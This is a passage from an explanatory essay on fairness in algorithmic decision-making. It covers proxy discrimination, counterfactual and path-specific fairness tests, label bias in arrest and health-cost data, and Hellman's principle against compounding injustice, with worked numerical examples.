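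Deleting a protected trait also achieves less as the number of other inputs grows. *Learning to Discriminate* (Davies and Douglas 2020) describes a "perfect proxy problem" for machine-learning tools in criminal sentencing. Even if developers withhold race, a tool might combine other traits into a perfect proxy for it, and could then treat every defendant exactly as it would if it had access to race.

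### When a trait counts as a proxy

Writers use "proxy" both for traits like language and for traits like income. *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* (2022) uses "proxy discrimination" for discriminatory effects that arise even when an algorithm has no information about race, which could include the effects of using income. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) analyses proxies in EU law by "proxy capacity", roughly whether a trait can stand in for the protected characteristic, and "proxy use", roughly whether the algorithm uses it that way. A postcode in a segregated city reveals a lot about race, so it has proxy capacity, but there may be no proxy use if an insurer uses it only to estimate flood risk.

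Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, formally define a proxy as any variable that the protected characteristic influences and that the modeller chooses to label a proxy. They have in mind observable traits, such as a name, that correlate strongly with the characteristic and that the modeller thinks should not affect the prediction. They focus on proxies partly because intervening on a name is easier to imagine than intervening on race.

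A prediction R involves no proxy discrimination if, for any two values p and p′ of the proxy P,

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

For example, changing the name on an application, and letting the consequences follow, should leave the distribution of scores unchanged. Ignoring the name may not be enough. If employers have been calling back fewer applicants with that name, people who have it will have less work experience, and a score based on experience will still depend on the name. Suppose a one-unit increase in P changes another trait X by β, and the score is λ₁P + λ₂X. The total effect of P on the score is λ₁ + λ₂β, which is zero if λ₁ = −λ₂β. As with the red cars, the model may have to use P to cancel P's influence through X.

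Philosophers and lawyers usually divide discrimination into direct discrimination, which means treating people worse because of their group, and indirect discrimination, which means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a group. *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect* (Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen, 2025) argues that some clear cases of discrimination fit neither description. It proposes a third category, "non-direct discrimination", which covers important types of algorithmic discrimination and some cases of implicit bias.

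The lender's rule about language shows why such a category might be useful. The rule doesn't use race, but it would be odd to call it neutral, since it improves predictions only by identifying members of the minority. One could call it direct discrimination in disguise, which seems right if someone chose the rule to exclude the minority, but less so if an algorithm found the correlation and nobody intended to exclude anyone. The new category doesn't settle what to think about income, which predicts default within each group.

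### Testing every path or only some

Kusner and colleagues propose a stricter standard than unawareness. A prediction is counterfactually fair if, for a person with traits x who belongs to group a, its distribution would have been the same had the person belonged to any other group a′. In symbols,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the person would have received as a member of group a′, taking into account everything that group membership would have changed.

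An invented loan application can illustrate the three steps of applying the definition. Hiring discrimination lowers the average income of minority applicants from $40,000 to $34,000. They also ask for loans of ten years on average, against eight for other applicants, because more of them prefer small monthly payments. The lender gives 2 points for every $1,000 of income, deducts 3 for every year of the loan, and approves scores of 60 or more. A minority applicant who earns $38,000 and asks for ten years scores 76 − 30 = 46, so the lender refuses her.

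The first step, abduction, uses her data to infer what is particular to her. She earns $4,000 more than the average for her group and asks for a loan of typical length. The second step, action, changes her group to the majority. The third step, prediction, recalculates everything that her group affects. She would have earned $44,000 and asked for eight years, for a score of 88 − 24 = 64. The lender would have approved the loan, so the score is not counterfactually fair.

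The simplest way to satisfy the test is to use only traits that the protected characteristic doesn't influence. Few traits qualify, but a model can also use what it infers through abduction, such as that an applicant earns $4,000 more than expected.

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object that some of a characteristic's influence may be fair. They require only that the decision would have been the same if the characteristic had been different along the unfair paths. Suppose the path through income is unfair but the path through the length of the loan is fair. The applicant's corrected income is $44,000, but she still asks for a ten-year loan. Her score is 88 − 30 = 58, and the lender refuses her.

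The applicant, the data and the causal graph are the same in both calculations. She gets the loan only if someone judges her request for a longer loan to be an unfair effect of her minority status. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* notes that the two tests are the same when the path-specific test covers every path.

Chiappa and Gillam's method corrects the applicant's income instead of discarding it. Some earlier methods average over any variable on an unfair path, which would also remove the information that she earns more than most people in her position.

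Other tests depend on labelling variables instead of paths. Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable "resolving" if the protected characteristic influences it in a way the modeller accepts as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a path from the characteristic reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. They call this the sceptic's viewpoint, because every path is suspect unless a resolving variable lies on it. Under their benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy.

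Salimi and colleagues define justifiable fairness in terms of the admissible attributes introduced earlier. The definition, as restated in *CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025), requires that changing the sensitive attribute make no difference to the decision when we fix all the admissible attributes by intervention, no matter which other attributes, if any, we also fix. A classifier meets this condition if every path from the sensitive attribute to the decision contains at least one admissible attribute.

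Labelling a variable is less precise than labelling a causal path. A modeller who labels income admissible also accepts the effects of everything that influenced it, including discrimination in hiring. A modeller who labels paths can accept the effect of a preference for part-time work and reject the effect of discriminatory pay, though both run through income. But this requires knowing how much each contributed to income.

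In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim place the possible standards on a spectrum, from requiring that the characteristic have no direct effect on the decision to requiring that it have no effect at all. Business necessity, a legal term for a practice's relevance to the business, determines which standard is appropriate.

| Test | What it requires | What a person must decide |
|---|---|---|
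| Counterfactual fairness | No influence along any path | Which characteristics to protect |
| Path-specific fairness | No influence along unfair paths | Which paths are unfair |
| No unresolved discrimination | A resolving variable on every path | Which variables are resolving |
| Justifiable fairness | No influence once the admissible attributes are fixed | Which attributes are admissible |
| Business necessity | No influence except through necessary mechanisms | Which mechanisms are necessary |

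Counterfactual fairness treats all causal paths alike, but it still requires a judgment about which characteristics to protect. Kusner and colleagues take the list of protected characteristics as given, but add that it should normally include the causes of those characteristics. If race is protected, for example, the mother's race should be too. In the valley example, this advice would sensibly add descent from the families who lost their farms. In the two counties, it would add migration, a common cause of religion and age, and the rule about age would then fail the test. The two causal graphs look alike, so the reason for treating descent and migration differently must be moral.

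Kilbertus's later thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), describes labelling variables as making "deliberate judgment calls". Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, even once someone has chosen the labels, no criterion based only on frequencies can generally determine whether the most accurate predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination, because different causal graphs can produce the same data.

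### The Berkeley admissions data

The 1973 Berkeley admissions dispute is the standard example of an acceptable path. Statistics textbooks usually present the figures for the six largest departments.

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
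| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 44.5% | 1,835 | 30.4% |

The gap of 14 percentage points in the six departments is larger than the university-wide gap of about 10 points. *Causal Fairness Analysis* reports that men were "14% more likely" to be admitted, which matches the gap in the six departments if it means percentage points. About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which accepted most of their applicants.

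Chiappa and Gillam's definitions let us divide this gap into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect of being a woman is the change in the men's overall admission rate if they applied to the same departments but were admitted at each department's rate for women. Their overall rate would be 51.6%, 7 points above their actual rate. The indirect effect is the change from then replacing the men's choice of departments with the women's, which lowers the rate by 21 points to the women's actual 30.4%. The direct effect therefore favours women, but the choice of department more than reverses it.

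These sizes depend on whose choices we hold fixed. If men had instead applied to departments in the same proportions as women, and each department had admitted them at its usual rate for men, 30.2% would have got in, compared with 30.4% of women. The direct advantage for women shrinks from 7 points to about a tenth of a point, mainly because their advantage was largest in department A, where few of them applied. Both calculations assume that no unrecorded factor, such as preparation in mathematics, influences both the choice of department and the chance of admission.

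The women's disadvantage runs entirely through the choice of department, so whether the university was unfair depends on whether that path is acceptable. Chiappa and Gillam simply state that this effect of gender "is not unfair". Kilbertus and colleagues use department choice as their example of a resolving variable. Kusner and colleagues reason that if applicants control the choice, "free-will overrides whatever possible cultural background conditions" led to it.

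This reason is weaker if schools steered girls away from certain subjects. Peter Bickel and his colleagues, who first analysed the data in 1975, thought that socialisation and education had steered women towards more crowded and less well-funded fields. The path then runs from gender to schooling, from schooling to department and from department to admission. Tests that treat department choice as resolving or admissible still allow this path, because they don't account for what influenced the choice. A path-specific test could treat steering as unfair and a genuine preference for literature as fair, but the admissions records don't show which women were steered.

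A woman whom department F rejected might truthfully say that if she had been a man, she would have studied more mathematics, applied to department A and been admitted. Her complaint resembles that of the innocent minority defendant. In a footnote, Plečko and Bareinboim suggest that society may be "guilty" of creating the wrong incentives while the university itself may not be discriminatory. Di Bello and colleagues do not accept a similar defence from the court.

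Accepting the defence for Department F but rejecting it for the court may be consistent, because their situations differ. Department F has few places and has to choose among applicants, and giving this woman a place would not restore the mathematics she missed. The court could stop using income and childhood violence as evidence of guilt.

But this defends department F better than it defends the university, which decides how many places each department has. If the university kept certain departments small because they attracted women, the link between department and admission would itself be a product of discrimination. So department choice seems an acceptable basis for a department's own decisions, but it doesn't show that the university as a whole treated women fairly.

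### A way of life that lowers income

Di Bello and colleagues argue that path-based tests are too permissive. Suppose people of a certain race tend to stay out of the "rat race" because of cultural preferences that are part of their racial identity. They earn less as a result, but nobody has discriminated against them. If this makes the path from race to income acceptable, a court that treats low income as evidence of guilt will pass the test. Yet an innocent member of this group faces a higher risk of wrongful conviction because of a way of life that his community values. Di Bello and colleagues think the court is unfair to such people and that counterfactual fairness explains why.

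Convicting people partly because they are poor burdens a whole community for living according to its racial identity. An employer who bans head coverings creates a similar problem for a religion that requires them, even though believers cover their heads willingly. One might object that the unfairness has little to do with race, and that perhaps courts shouldn't convict anyone partly because they are poor. A lawyer from the majority who gives up a large salary to write poetry faces the same extra risk of conviction, and seems to have much the same complaint. However, the poet's choice is an individual one.

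The objection is strong against the view that a path is unfair only if someone did wrong along it, but path-specific fairness lets the modeller label a path unfair for any reason. A lender might reasonably consider a low income when deciding how much a person can afford to repay, even if a court shouldn't use the same income as evidence of guilt. The income has the same history in both cases, so the difference must lie in how the decision-maker uses it. Because the modeller can label the path differently in each case, the counterexample doesn't refute the path-specific test. But this also means that knowing why a group earns less is not enough to apply the test.

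### When every path counts as unfair

Counterfactual fairness avoids that problem by treating every path as unfair, but this seems too strict in other cases. *How I Would have been Differently Treated* (Loi, Nappo and Viganò, 2023) discusses an example by the philosopher Clinton Castro. A company needs a fluent Spanish speaker and tests the applicants. Simon, who isn't Hispanic and never studied Spanish, fails. He would have passed if he had been Hispanic, so the test is not counterfactually fair, yet it doesn't seem unfair to him.

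Kusner and colleagues consider a world in which prejudiced employers reject minority applicants, and the resulting unemployment leads some of them to default on loans. A lender who knew exactly who would default would still violate counterfactual fairness by acting on that knowledge, because minority status influences the defaults.

They accept this result because they want predictions to remove the effects of past bias. They acknowledge that it may seem unfair to banks, but suggest that fairer lending could, for example, increase the number of successful businesses owned by women and so reduce discrimination over time. That is an argument for making lenders help repair an injustice, but it doesn't show that a lender who declines a loan it knows will fail has judged the applicant unfairly.

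Loi and colleagues keep the counterfactual but treat it only as necessary, not sufficient, for wrongful discrimination. They call a process K-discrimination if the person it affects would have had a different chance of the same treatment in a nearby world where they belonged to another socially salient group. A group is socially salient if perceived membership of it matters in many kinds of social interaction. A nearby world keeps society as it is and changes only the person's membership and whatever follows from it.

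This deals with Simon, who meets the condition without being a victim of discrimination. In another of their examples, a company buys machinery that only workers at least 1.75 metres tall can operate, so many women lose their jobs. This case also meets the condition, since sex influences height. They consider the purchase discrimination that is wrong in at least one respect, though it might be justified overall if new safety rules required the machinery and no alternative existed.

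But the condition can't explain why the height requirement is discrimination and the Spanish test is not. One possible reason is that the job itself requires Spanish, whereas the company could perhaps have bought different machines. That is a judgment about necessity, much like deciding whether a mediator is acceptable.

It is also doubtful that the condition is necessary. Loi and colleagues imagine Hans, a sexist German employer who rejects an Italian man named Andrea because he thinks Andrea is a woman. Hans would have made the same decision if Andrea had been a woman with the same name, so they conclude that Hans wronged Andrea but did not discriminate against him. Many people would disagree, since Hans rejected Andrea for his perceived sex. Kilbertus and colleagues' proxy test gives a different answer if the name is labelled a proxy, because changing the name to Markus would have changed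 the decision.

### Methods from 2024 to 2026

Newer methods make causal tests easier to apply, but they still depend on judgments about which influences are acceptable. *Uncovering Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024) describes two ways to choose a comparator, the person with whom a complainant is compared. The standard *ceteris paribus* comparator differs only in the protected characteristic. The paper recommends a *mutatis mutandis* comparator, which also reflects the differences that the characteristic brings about. For the loan applicant, the *ceteris paribus* comparator is a majority applicant who earns $38,000 and wants a ten-year loan, whom the lender would also refuse. The *mutatis mutandis* comparator earns $44,000 and wants eight years, and the lender would approve the loan. The choice of comparator therefore determines whether indirect influence counts.

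Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) developed counterfactual situation testing, a method for detecting individual discrimination in a classifier's past decisions. It examines what the classifier would have decided if the complainant's protected status had been different.

Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, try to avoid relying on a user-supplied causal graph. They warn that a wrong graph, such as one that omits an arrow from a protected characteristic, can lead to "fairwashing", in which an unfair system appears fair. They trained their model on data from about 1.5 million artificial causal models. For each causal model, they generated biased outcomes, then fair ones by deleting every arrow out of the protected characteristic. The trained model learned to predict the fair outcomes from the biased data. A user only has to specify which column contains the protected characteristic.

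This is convenient, but deleting every arrow treats all influence as unfair, so an employer using the model would also have to reject the influence of ethnicity on Spanish skills. Different graphs can fit the same data, so the model's answer must depend partly on which graphs were common in its training.

Zheng and colleagues' method also does not need a supplied graph, but it requires the user to specify which attributes are admissible. In their example, an employer hires men for manual labour more often than women, regardless of strength. The method changes the hiring records to remove this bias while preserving the realistic variation in strength among men and women. This depends on the user's decision that strength is an acceptable reason to hire.

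*Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) adapts path-based tests to characteristics that vary continuously, such as age. It measures influence along a path by multiplying the effects of its steps. If each additional year of age adds 0.1 recorded offences, and each offence adds 0.5 points to a risk score, the influence along that path is 0.05 points per year. The influence must be zero along any path that isn't allowed, and each step of an allowed path must have the same effect in the model as in the data.

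In their example, based on COMPAS, age and race are protected attributes and the number of prior offences is labelled a business necessity. Under their definition, a fully fair predictor is therefore required, not just permitted, to reproduce the influence of prior offences on the recorded outcome. If police recorded more offences by members of one race for the same conduct, the predictor's scores would have to reflect that difference.

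## False records and accurate records of an unjust past

If police record more offences by one group for the same conduct, a model trained on police records will be wrong about crime. But if hiring discrimination lowers an applicant's income, a record of that income is accurate, because the applicant really does earn less. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) distinguishes these two ways injustice can affect data and bases a moral principle on the distinction.

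"Accuracy-affecting injustice" makes the data wrong. In one of Hellman's examples, an employer uses an algorithm to predict which applicants will succeed, and measures success by managers' reviews of past employees. If the managers underrated women, the algorithm will associate being a woman with poor work, even though the women worked just as well as the men. "Nonaccuracy-affecting injustice" changes people's circumstances but leaves the data correct. If politicians unjustly underfund schools in poor neighbourhoods, some children will leave school less prepared for a job, and data that record this will be accurate.

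Better measurement helps only when the data are wrong. If the employer replaced the reviews with sales figures, the women's ratings would rise to match their work. But if the lender in the earlier example checked every payslip, it would still find that minority applicants earn $34,000 on average and other applicants $40,000. Hellman expects inaccuracies due to injustice to become less common as data collection improves, which makes cases like the lender's, where the data are accurate, more important.

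Whether a record is false also depends on what someone infers from it. A person's past salary is an accurate record of what they earned, but a poor measure of their skill if employers underpaid them. A list of arrests can likewise be correct but misleading about who committed crimes.

### Arrests as a measure of offending

Most risk tools in criminal justice forecast arrests because, as Mayson points out, nobody has a list of who committed which crimes. In 2017, US police agencies that reported their figures cleared 45.6% of violent offences and 17.6% of property offences by arrest. Leaving wrongful arrests aside, a group's arrest rate depends on how often its members offend and how often police catch those who do:

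P(arrest) = P(offence) × P(arrest | offence)

Suppose a city has two groups of 1,000 people, easterners and westerners. Few police patrol where the easterners live, and many patrol where the westerners live. In each group, 200 people commit an offence during the year.

| | Offenders | Offenders arrested | Offenders not arrested | Arrest rate of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easterners | 200 | 50 | 150 | 5% |
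| Westerners | 200 | 100 | 100 | 10% |

Being a westerner doubles the chance of arrest but is no evidence of offending. A tool that gives westerners a 10% risk and easterners a 5% risk predicts arrests accurately, so an auditor who compares its scores with arrest records will find nothing wrong. But arrest records don't distinguish this case from one in which westerners offend twice as often and police catch both groups equally, or one in which westerners offend four times as often and police catch them half as often per offence.

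Using past arrests as a predictor adds another problem. Suppose the same 400 people offend again the next year, and police again catch a quarter of the eastern offenders and half of the western ones. Among people with no past arrest, 150 of 950 easterners (16%) will offend, compared with 100 of 900 westerners (11%). A clean record is better evidence of good behaviour in the west because police there catch a larger share of offenders. Yet police will arrest about 4% of these easterners and 6% of these westerners. A tool trained on arrests will therefore rate these westerners as riskier, although they are less likely to offend.

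US arrest records seem to exaggerate racial differences in drug crime. Mayson notes that Black and white people use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it much more often. Mayson also calculates that the national arrest rate for Black people in 2017 was at least twice the rate for white people in every category except three related to alcohol, and about seven times as high for murder and robbery. These figures don't show how much of the difference comes from policing, and the share probably varies by crime.

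For some violent crimes, arrest records may instead understate Black people's share of offenders. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines about 3.5 million violent incidents in police records from 16 US states between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap was largest for aggravated assault (62% and 44%) and robbery (36% and 19%), and small for murder (73% and 67%) and rape (27% and 25%).

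Much of this gap comes from differences between places. In Memphis, 89% of the offenders in simple assaults were Black, and police made an arrest in 26% of cases. In the Nashville area, 57% of the offenders were Black, and police made an arrest in 54% of cases. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that people in communities with good reason to distrust the police may cooperate less. If police do neglect Black victims, that injustice makes their attackers look less dangerous in the records.

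The study covers only crimes that police knew about, and its incident records may contain mistakes by victims or police. When the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the size and direction of the link between race and arrest depended on which crimes they included, so they draw no conclusion about the effect of race itself. But the figures give good reason not to assume that arrests always overstate offending by Black people.

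### When another predictor makes the estimate worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that adding information can make a risk tool worse when its model learns from a biased label. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and it is biased if it differs systematically from the outcome that matters. The finding contradicts a common assumption among people who build risk tools, that more information can only help because a model can ignore a useless predictor.

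They first created artificial data in which both behaviour and neighbourhood affected arrests. One model predicted future arrests from past arrests alone, and a larger model also used the neighbourhood as a proxy for how heavily police patrolled it. The larger model always predicted arrests better, but the smaller model predicted behaviour better when the neighbourhood had little effect on behaviour. This is because, as with the easterners and westerners, if two people have the same arrest record, the one from the heavily policed area has probably offended less.

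They prove that adding a predictor worsens the estimate of the true outcome if, among people who are otherwise alike in the data, it correlates with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. This version of the result assumes that the predictor has a linear effect on the model's estimate. Their more general formula implies that a predictor can do harm even when both correlations have the same direction. If a one-unit increase in the predictor goes with an increase of c in the label and d in the true outcome, including it changes the mean squared error by

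c(c − 2d) × V

where V is the predictor's variance among people who are otherwise alike. When c is positive, the predictor makes the estimate worse if d is less than half of c.

Suppose people from a heavily policed area have an arrest rate 10 percentage points higher than others with the same age and record, but an offending rate only 3 points higher. A model trained on arrest records will overestimate their offending rate by 7 points if it includes the area, and underestimate it by 3 if it doesn't. The area is relevant evidence of offending, but the model is more accurate without it because the arrest records greatly exaggerate its importance.

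Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then used 25,918 real felony cases from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They had data on later arrests but not on later crimes, so they simulated the crimes with this formula:

P(new offence) = logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ)

The function logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability. Z is 1 if the arrest took place in a heavily policed area and 0 otherwise, and ρ (rho) is the assumed link between the area and offending. For example, a 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of offending if the arrest took place elsewhere. In a heavily policed area, the chance falls to 31% if ρ is −0.5 and rises to 55% if ρ is 0.5.

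The researchers trained one model on age and past arrests, and another on those plus the area. Adding the area made the model worse at identifying future offenders when ρ was negative and better when ρ was sufficiently positive. Developers cannot determine ρ from the arrest data, so they have to make an assumption about crime to decide whether to include the area.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove that extra predictors generally help if the label differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the predictors. Random recording errors are therefore less of a problem here than accurate records of uneven policing.

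### Health costs as a measure of health

Medical records let researchers compare a label with something much closer to the true outcome. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial algorithm that helps hospitals choose patients for a programme of extra care. They had its scores and later health data for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered those above the 55th for enrolment.

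The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it did this by predicting each patient's medical costs for the next year, without using race. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, later medical costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia. The scores did not reflect this because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

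All the patients had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may have trouble with transport, work or childcare, and that discrimination and distrust may also affect care. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of patients who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual later health, though, which no hospital could know in advance.

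A second experiment gives a better idea of what a new label could achieve. The researchers trained one model to predict costs and another to predict chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the cost model and 26.7% in the chronic-conditions model. However, the chronic-conditions model's highest-risk group accounted for a smaller share of all costs, 12.1% compared with 16.5% for the cost model's group.

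Zanger-Tishler and colleagues later found that the choice of predictors matters too. They trained two models to predict costs, using a synthetic version of the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. One model had 150 predictors. The other had 128 predictors about current health and left out past costs and demographic traits. At every programme size, the smaller model enrolled more Black patients and more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year.

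Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a label that combined costs with chronic conditions. The new label reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, or by 84% according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. Both figures describe the redesigned algorithm's performance, not changes in who received care. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) also cautions that the original findings came from one algorithm at one medical centre and may not apply elsewhere.

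More recent work supports the diagnosis. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) uses AEq, a measure based on how easily a model learns from each group's data, to compare Black and white patients. Among patients predicted to be at high risk, the difference between the groups was 0.47 when the label was total cost, but statistically indistinguishable from zero when the label was chronic conditions. Significant differences remained among lower-risk patients.

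Standards for medical data have begun to address the problem. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024), a set of consensus recommendations, asks those who document datasets to highlight labels with a high risk of bias, and gives the example of health-care cost used as a proxy for need. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the cost label would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. This seems right, and it explains why more precise accounting would not have helped the hospital, which already knew what it had spent but needed to know how ill its patients were.

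### Mayson's argument about prediction

Correcting a false record doesn't necessarily make predictions equal across groups. Mayson sums up the problem as "bias in, bias out" and compares prediction to a mirror, arguing that every prediction assumes the future will resemble the past unless someone intervenes. If the predicted event happened more often to one group in the past data, an accurate forecast will show it happening more often to that group again.

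The argument applies to judges as much as to software. A judge who estimates a defendant's risk also relies on the past, but draws on a vaguer collection of cases and memories. Replacing the software with a judge would leave the inequality in place and make it harder to see.

Mayson calls a difference between groups in the data a distortion if it doesn't match a difference in how often the underlying event occurs. Choosing a better label can sometimes correct a distortion. If the event rates do differ, a correct label will preserve the difference. This doesn't mean that members of one group are naturally more inclined to commit crime. Mayson attributes higher rates of crimes of poverty in some communities to segregation and a lack of resources and opportunity. Mayson also thinks white men commit a disproportionate share of major financial crimes because they hold most of the powerful jobs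 in finance.

This argument is convincing as long as the event to be predicted stays the same. But the choice of event can change the result a great deal, as the hospital data show. Mayson accepts this and considers that choice the key to racial disparity in prediction. The argument also depends on society staying much as it is. If employers stopped discriminating, a model trained on older data could underestimate the future incomes of minority workers, and its error would grow as conditions improved.

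The clearest examples of real differences are in income, education and health. More accurate payslips, exams or medical tests would confirm these differences, and could show that they are larger than previously thought.

The hospital data contain both a false record and a real difference. Costs understated how much care Black patients needed, but these patients were also less healthy on average, with 1.90 active chronic conditions compared with 1.20 for white patients. Blood tests also showed that their blood sugar was less well controlled on average. Measuring need by chronic conditions instead of costs removed an error and made the real difference more visible.

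Whether more accurate health data helps or hurts victims of injustice can depend on how the data is used. When a programme uses it to offer extra care, greater accuracy benefits Black patients. But if a life insurer used the same data to set premiums, the more accurately it measured illness, the more it would charge Black customers on average. To the extent that injustice caused the illness, better data would make the premiums reflect the effects of that injustice more closely.

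### How far the two can be separated

Separating a false record from a real difference requires a measure of the outcome that doesn't depend on that record. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle that used surveys and direct observation to estimate who delivered drugs. It found that, because police were concentrated in certain areas, Black people who delivered drugs were arrested at a higher rate than white people who did. Another study they cite measured speeding from mobile phone movements and found that the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for how much people sped. Such a measure is much harder to find for robbery or assault, because many victims never contact the police.

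Without an independent measure, an audit can only compare one part of the record with another. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, tested models of reoffending for racial bias and found bias against Black people under several definitions of fairness, but either no bias or bias against white people under others. The tests of error rates and calibration treated recorded recidivism as the truth, so they can show whether the models fit the records differently for each race, but not whether the records are equally reliable. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) propose criteria based on causal graphs for deciding when a label is biased, and examine how far a proxy can be used to judge fairness on the true outcome. Like other causal tests, these criteria require a correct graph.

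Isley, Gaebler and Goel avoided this difficulty in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) by creating the bias themselves. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as correct. They raised the men's scores and lowered the women's by an average of b points, then trained a model on the altered scores. The model received numerical summaries of essays, letters and other documents, but no field for gender.

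Leaving out that field made little difference, because the documents revealed gender anyway. Given the summaries of one random man and one random woman, another model could tell which was which 99.6% of the time. To measure bias, the researchers made male and female versions of each application by changing details such as names, pronouns and titles. The average advantage of the male version was

−0.67 + 2b × 0.912

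The value 0.912 measures how strongly the changes altered the applicant's apparent gender. If b is 1, the male version scores about 1.15 points higher than the female version. As b rose to 2.5, the share of women among the top fifth of applicants fell almost to zero.

The −0.67 means that the model favoured women even when it learned from the unaltered scores. Isley and colleagues think the summaries may have missed qualities that mattered for admission and were more common among women, so the model used signs of gender as a substitute for them. Models with more information about the applicants showed almost no such bias. A model can therefore look unfair because of missing information as well as biased labels, and the two causes are often indistinguishable in practice. Missing information could have led Amazon's hiring algorithm to penalise CVs containing the word "women's", though people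 usually blame biased hiring in the past.

The two problems can also hide each other. With these figures, if b were about 0.37, the bias in the labels would cancel the effect of the missing information. Swapping the applicants' gender would then make no difference on average, even though the model was trained on scores biased against women. Isley and colleagues could detect this because they knew exactly how much bias they had added, but an admissions office would not know how much bias its own past decisions contained.

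How well researchers can tell false records from accurate ones depends mostly on the outcome being predicted. For health, they can check costs against diagnoses and blood tests, though diagnoses may also miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor. For drug offences, surveys provide a rough check. For crime in general, Mayson accepts that it may sometimes be impossible to tell a distortion from a real difference. When nobody can observe the true outcome, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend testing a range of plausible assumptions about it. If different reasonable assumptions about policing change which of two defendants looks more dangerous, arrest records alone cannot justify treating either as the greater risk.

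## The objection from compounding injustice

Better records don't help a loan applicant who really does earn less because employers discriminated against her. Hellman argues that a lender has a moral reason not to hold this low income against the applicant, even if it predicts default. Hellman calls the underlying principle the anti-compounding injustice principle.

The principle differs from the duties to make society more just and to compensate victims. Hellman thinks people may also have those duties, but asks how someone who has fulfilled them should treat a victim of injustice today. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017), Hellman takes the idea from a 1969 US case about a company whose seniority system effectively kept Black workers out of its better-paid jobs. The court held that an employer who carries the effects of past discrimination into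 the present is still discriminating, unless safety and efficiency require doing so.

The argument has three premises:

1. A person or institution compounds an injustice if it takes the injustice, or a direct effect of it, as a reason for acting, and thereby makes the victim's harm worse.
2. If an action would compound an injustice, that is a moral reason against the action.
3. Other reasons can outweigh this one.

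A decision-maker therefore always has some reason, though not always a decisive one, not to use an unjustly caused trait against the victim.

### Amy, Aliyah and Darnell

Hellman's clearest case is Amy, whose partner abuses her. The abuse makes her more likely to die within the year, and leaving may not help, because women who leave an abuser are at especially high risk of being killed. A life insurer that sets premiums by risk will charge her more. The insurer uses the abuse itself as its reason, and adds a financial harm to the physical and emotional ones. Hellman chose the word "compound" because it can mean both to mix and to make worse, and the harm of the high premium is a mixture of the abuser's actions and the insurer's.

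Aliyah went to a poor school in a poor neighbourhood because the authorities distributed resources unjustly. An employer turns her down because she lacks skills that many employers want. This employer doesn't care what kind of school she attended, so its link to the injustice is weaker than the insurer's. Hellman agrees that the state is more to blame, but thinks the employer still bears some responsibility because it chose its hiring criteria and their weights in a society where some people lack skills because of injustice. The first premise mentions direct effects to include cases like this.

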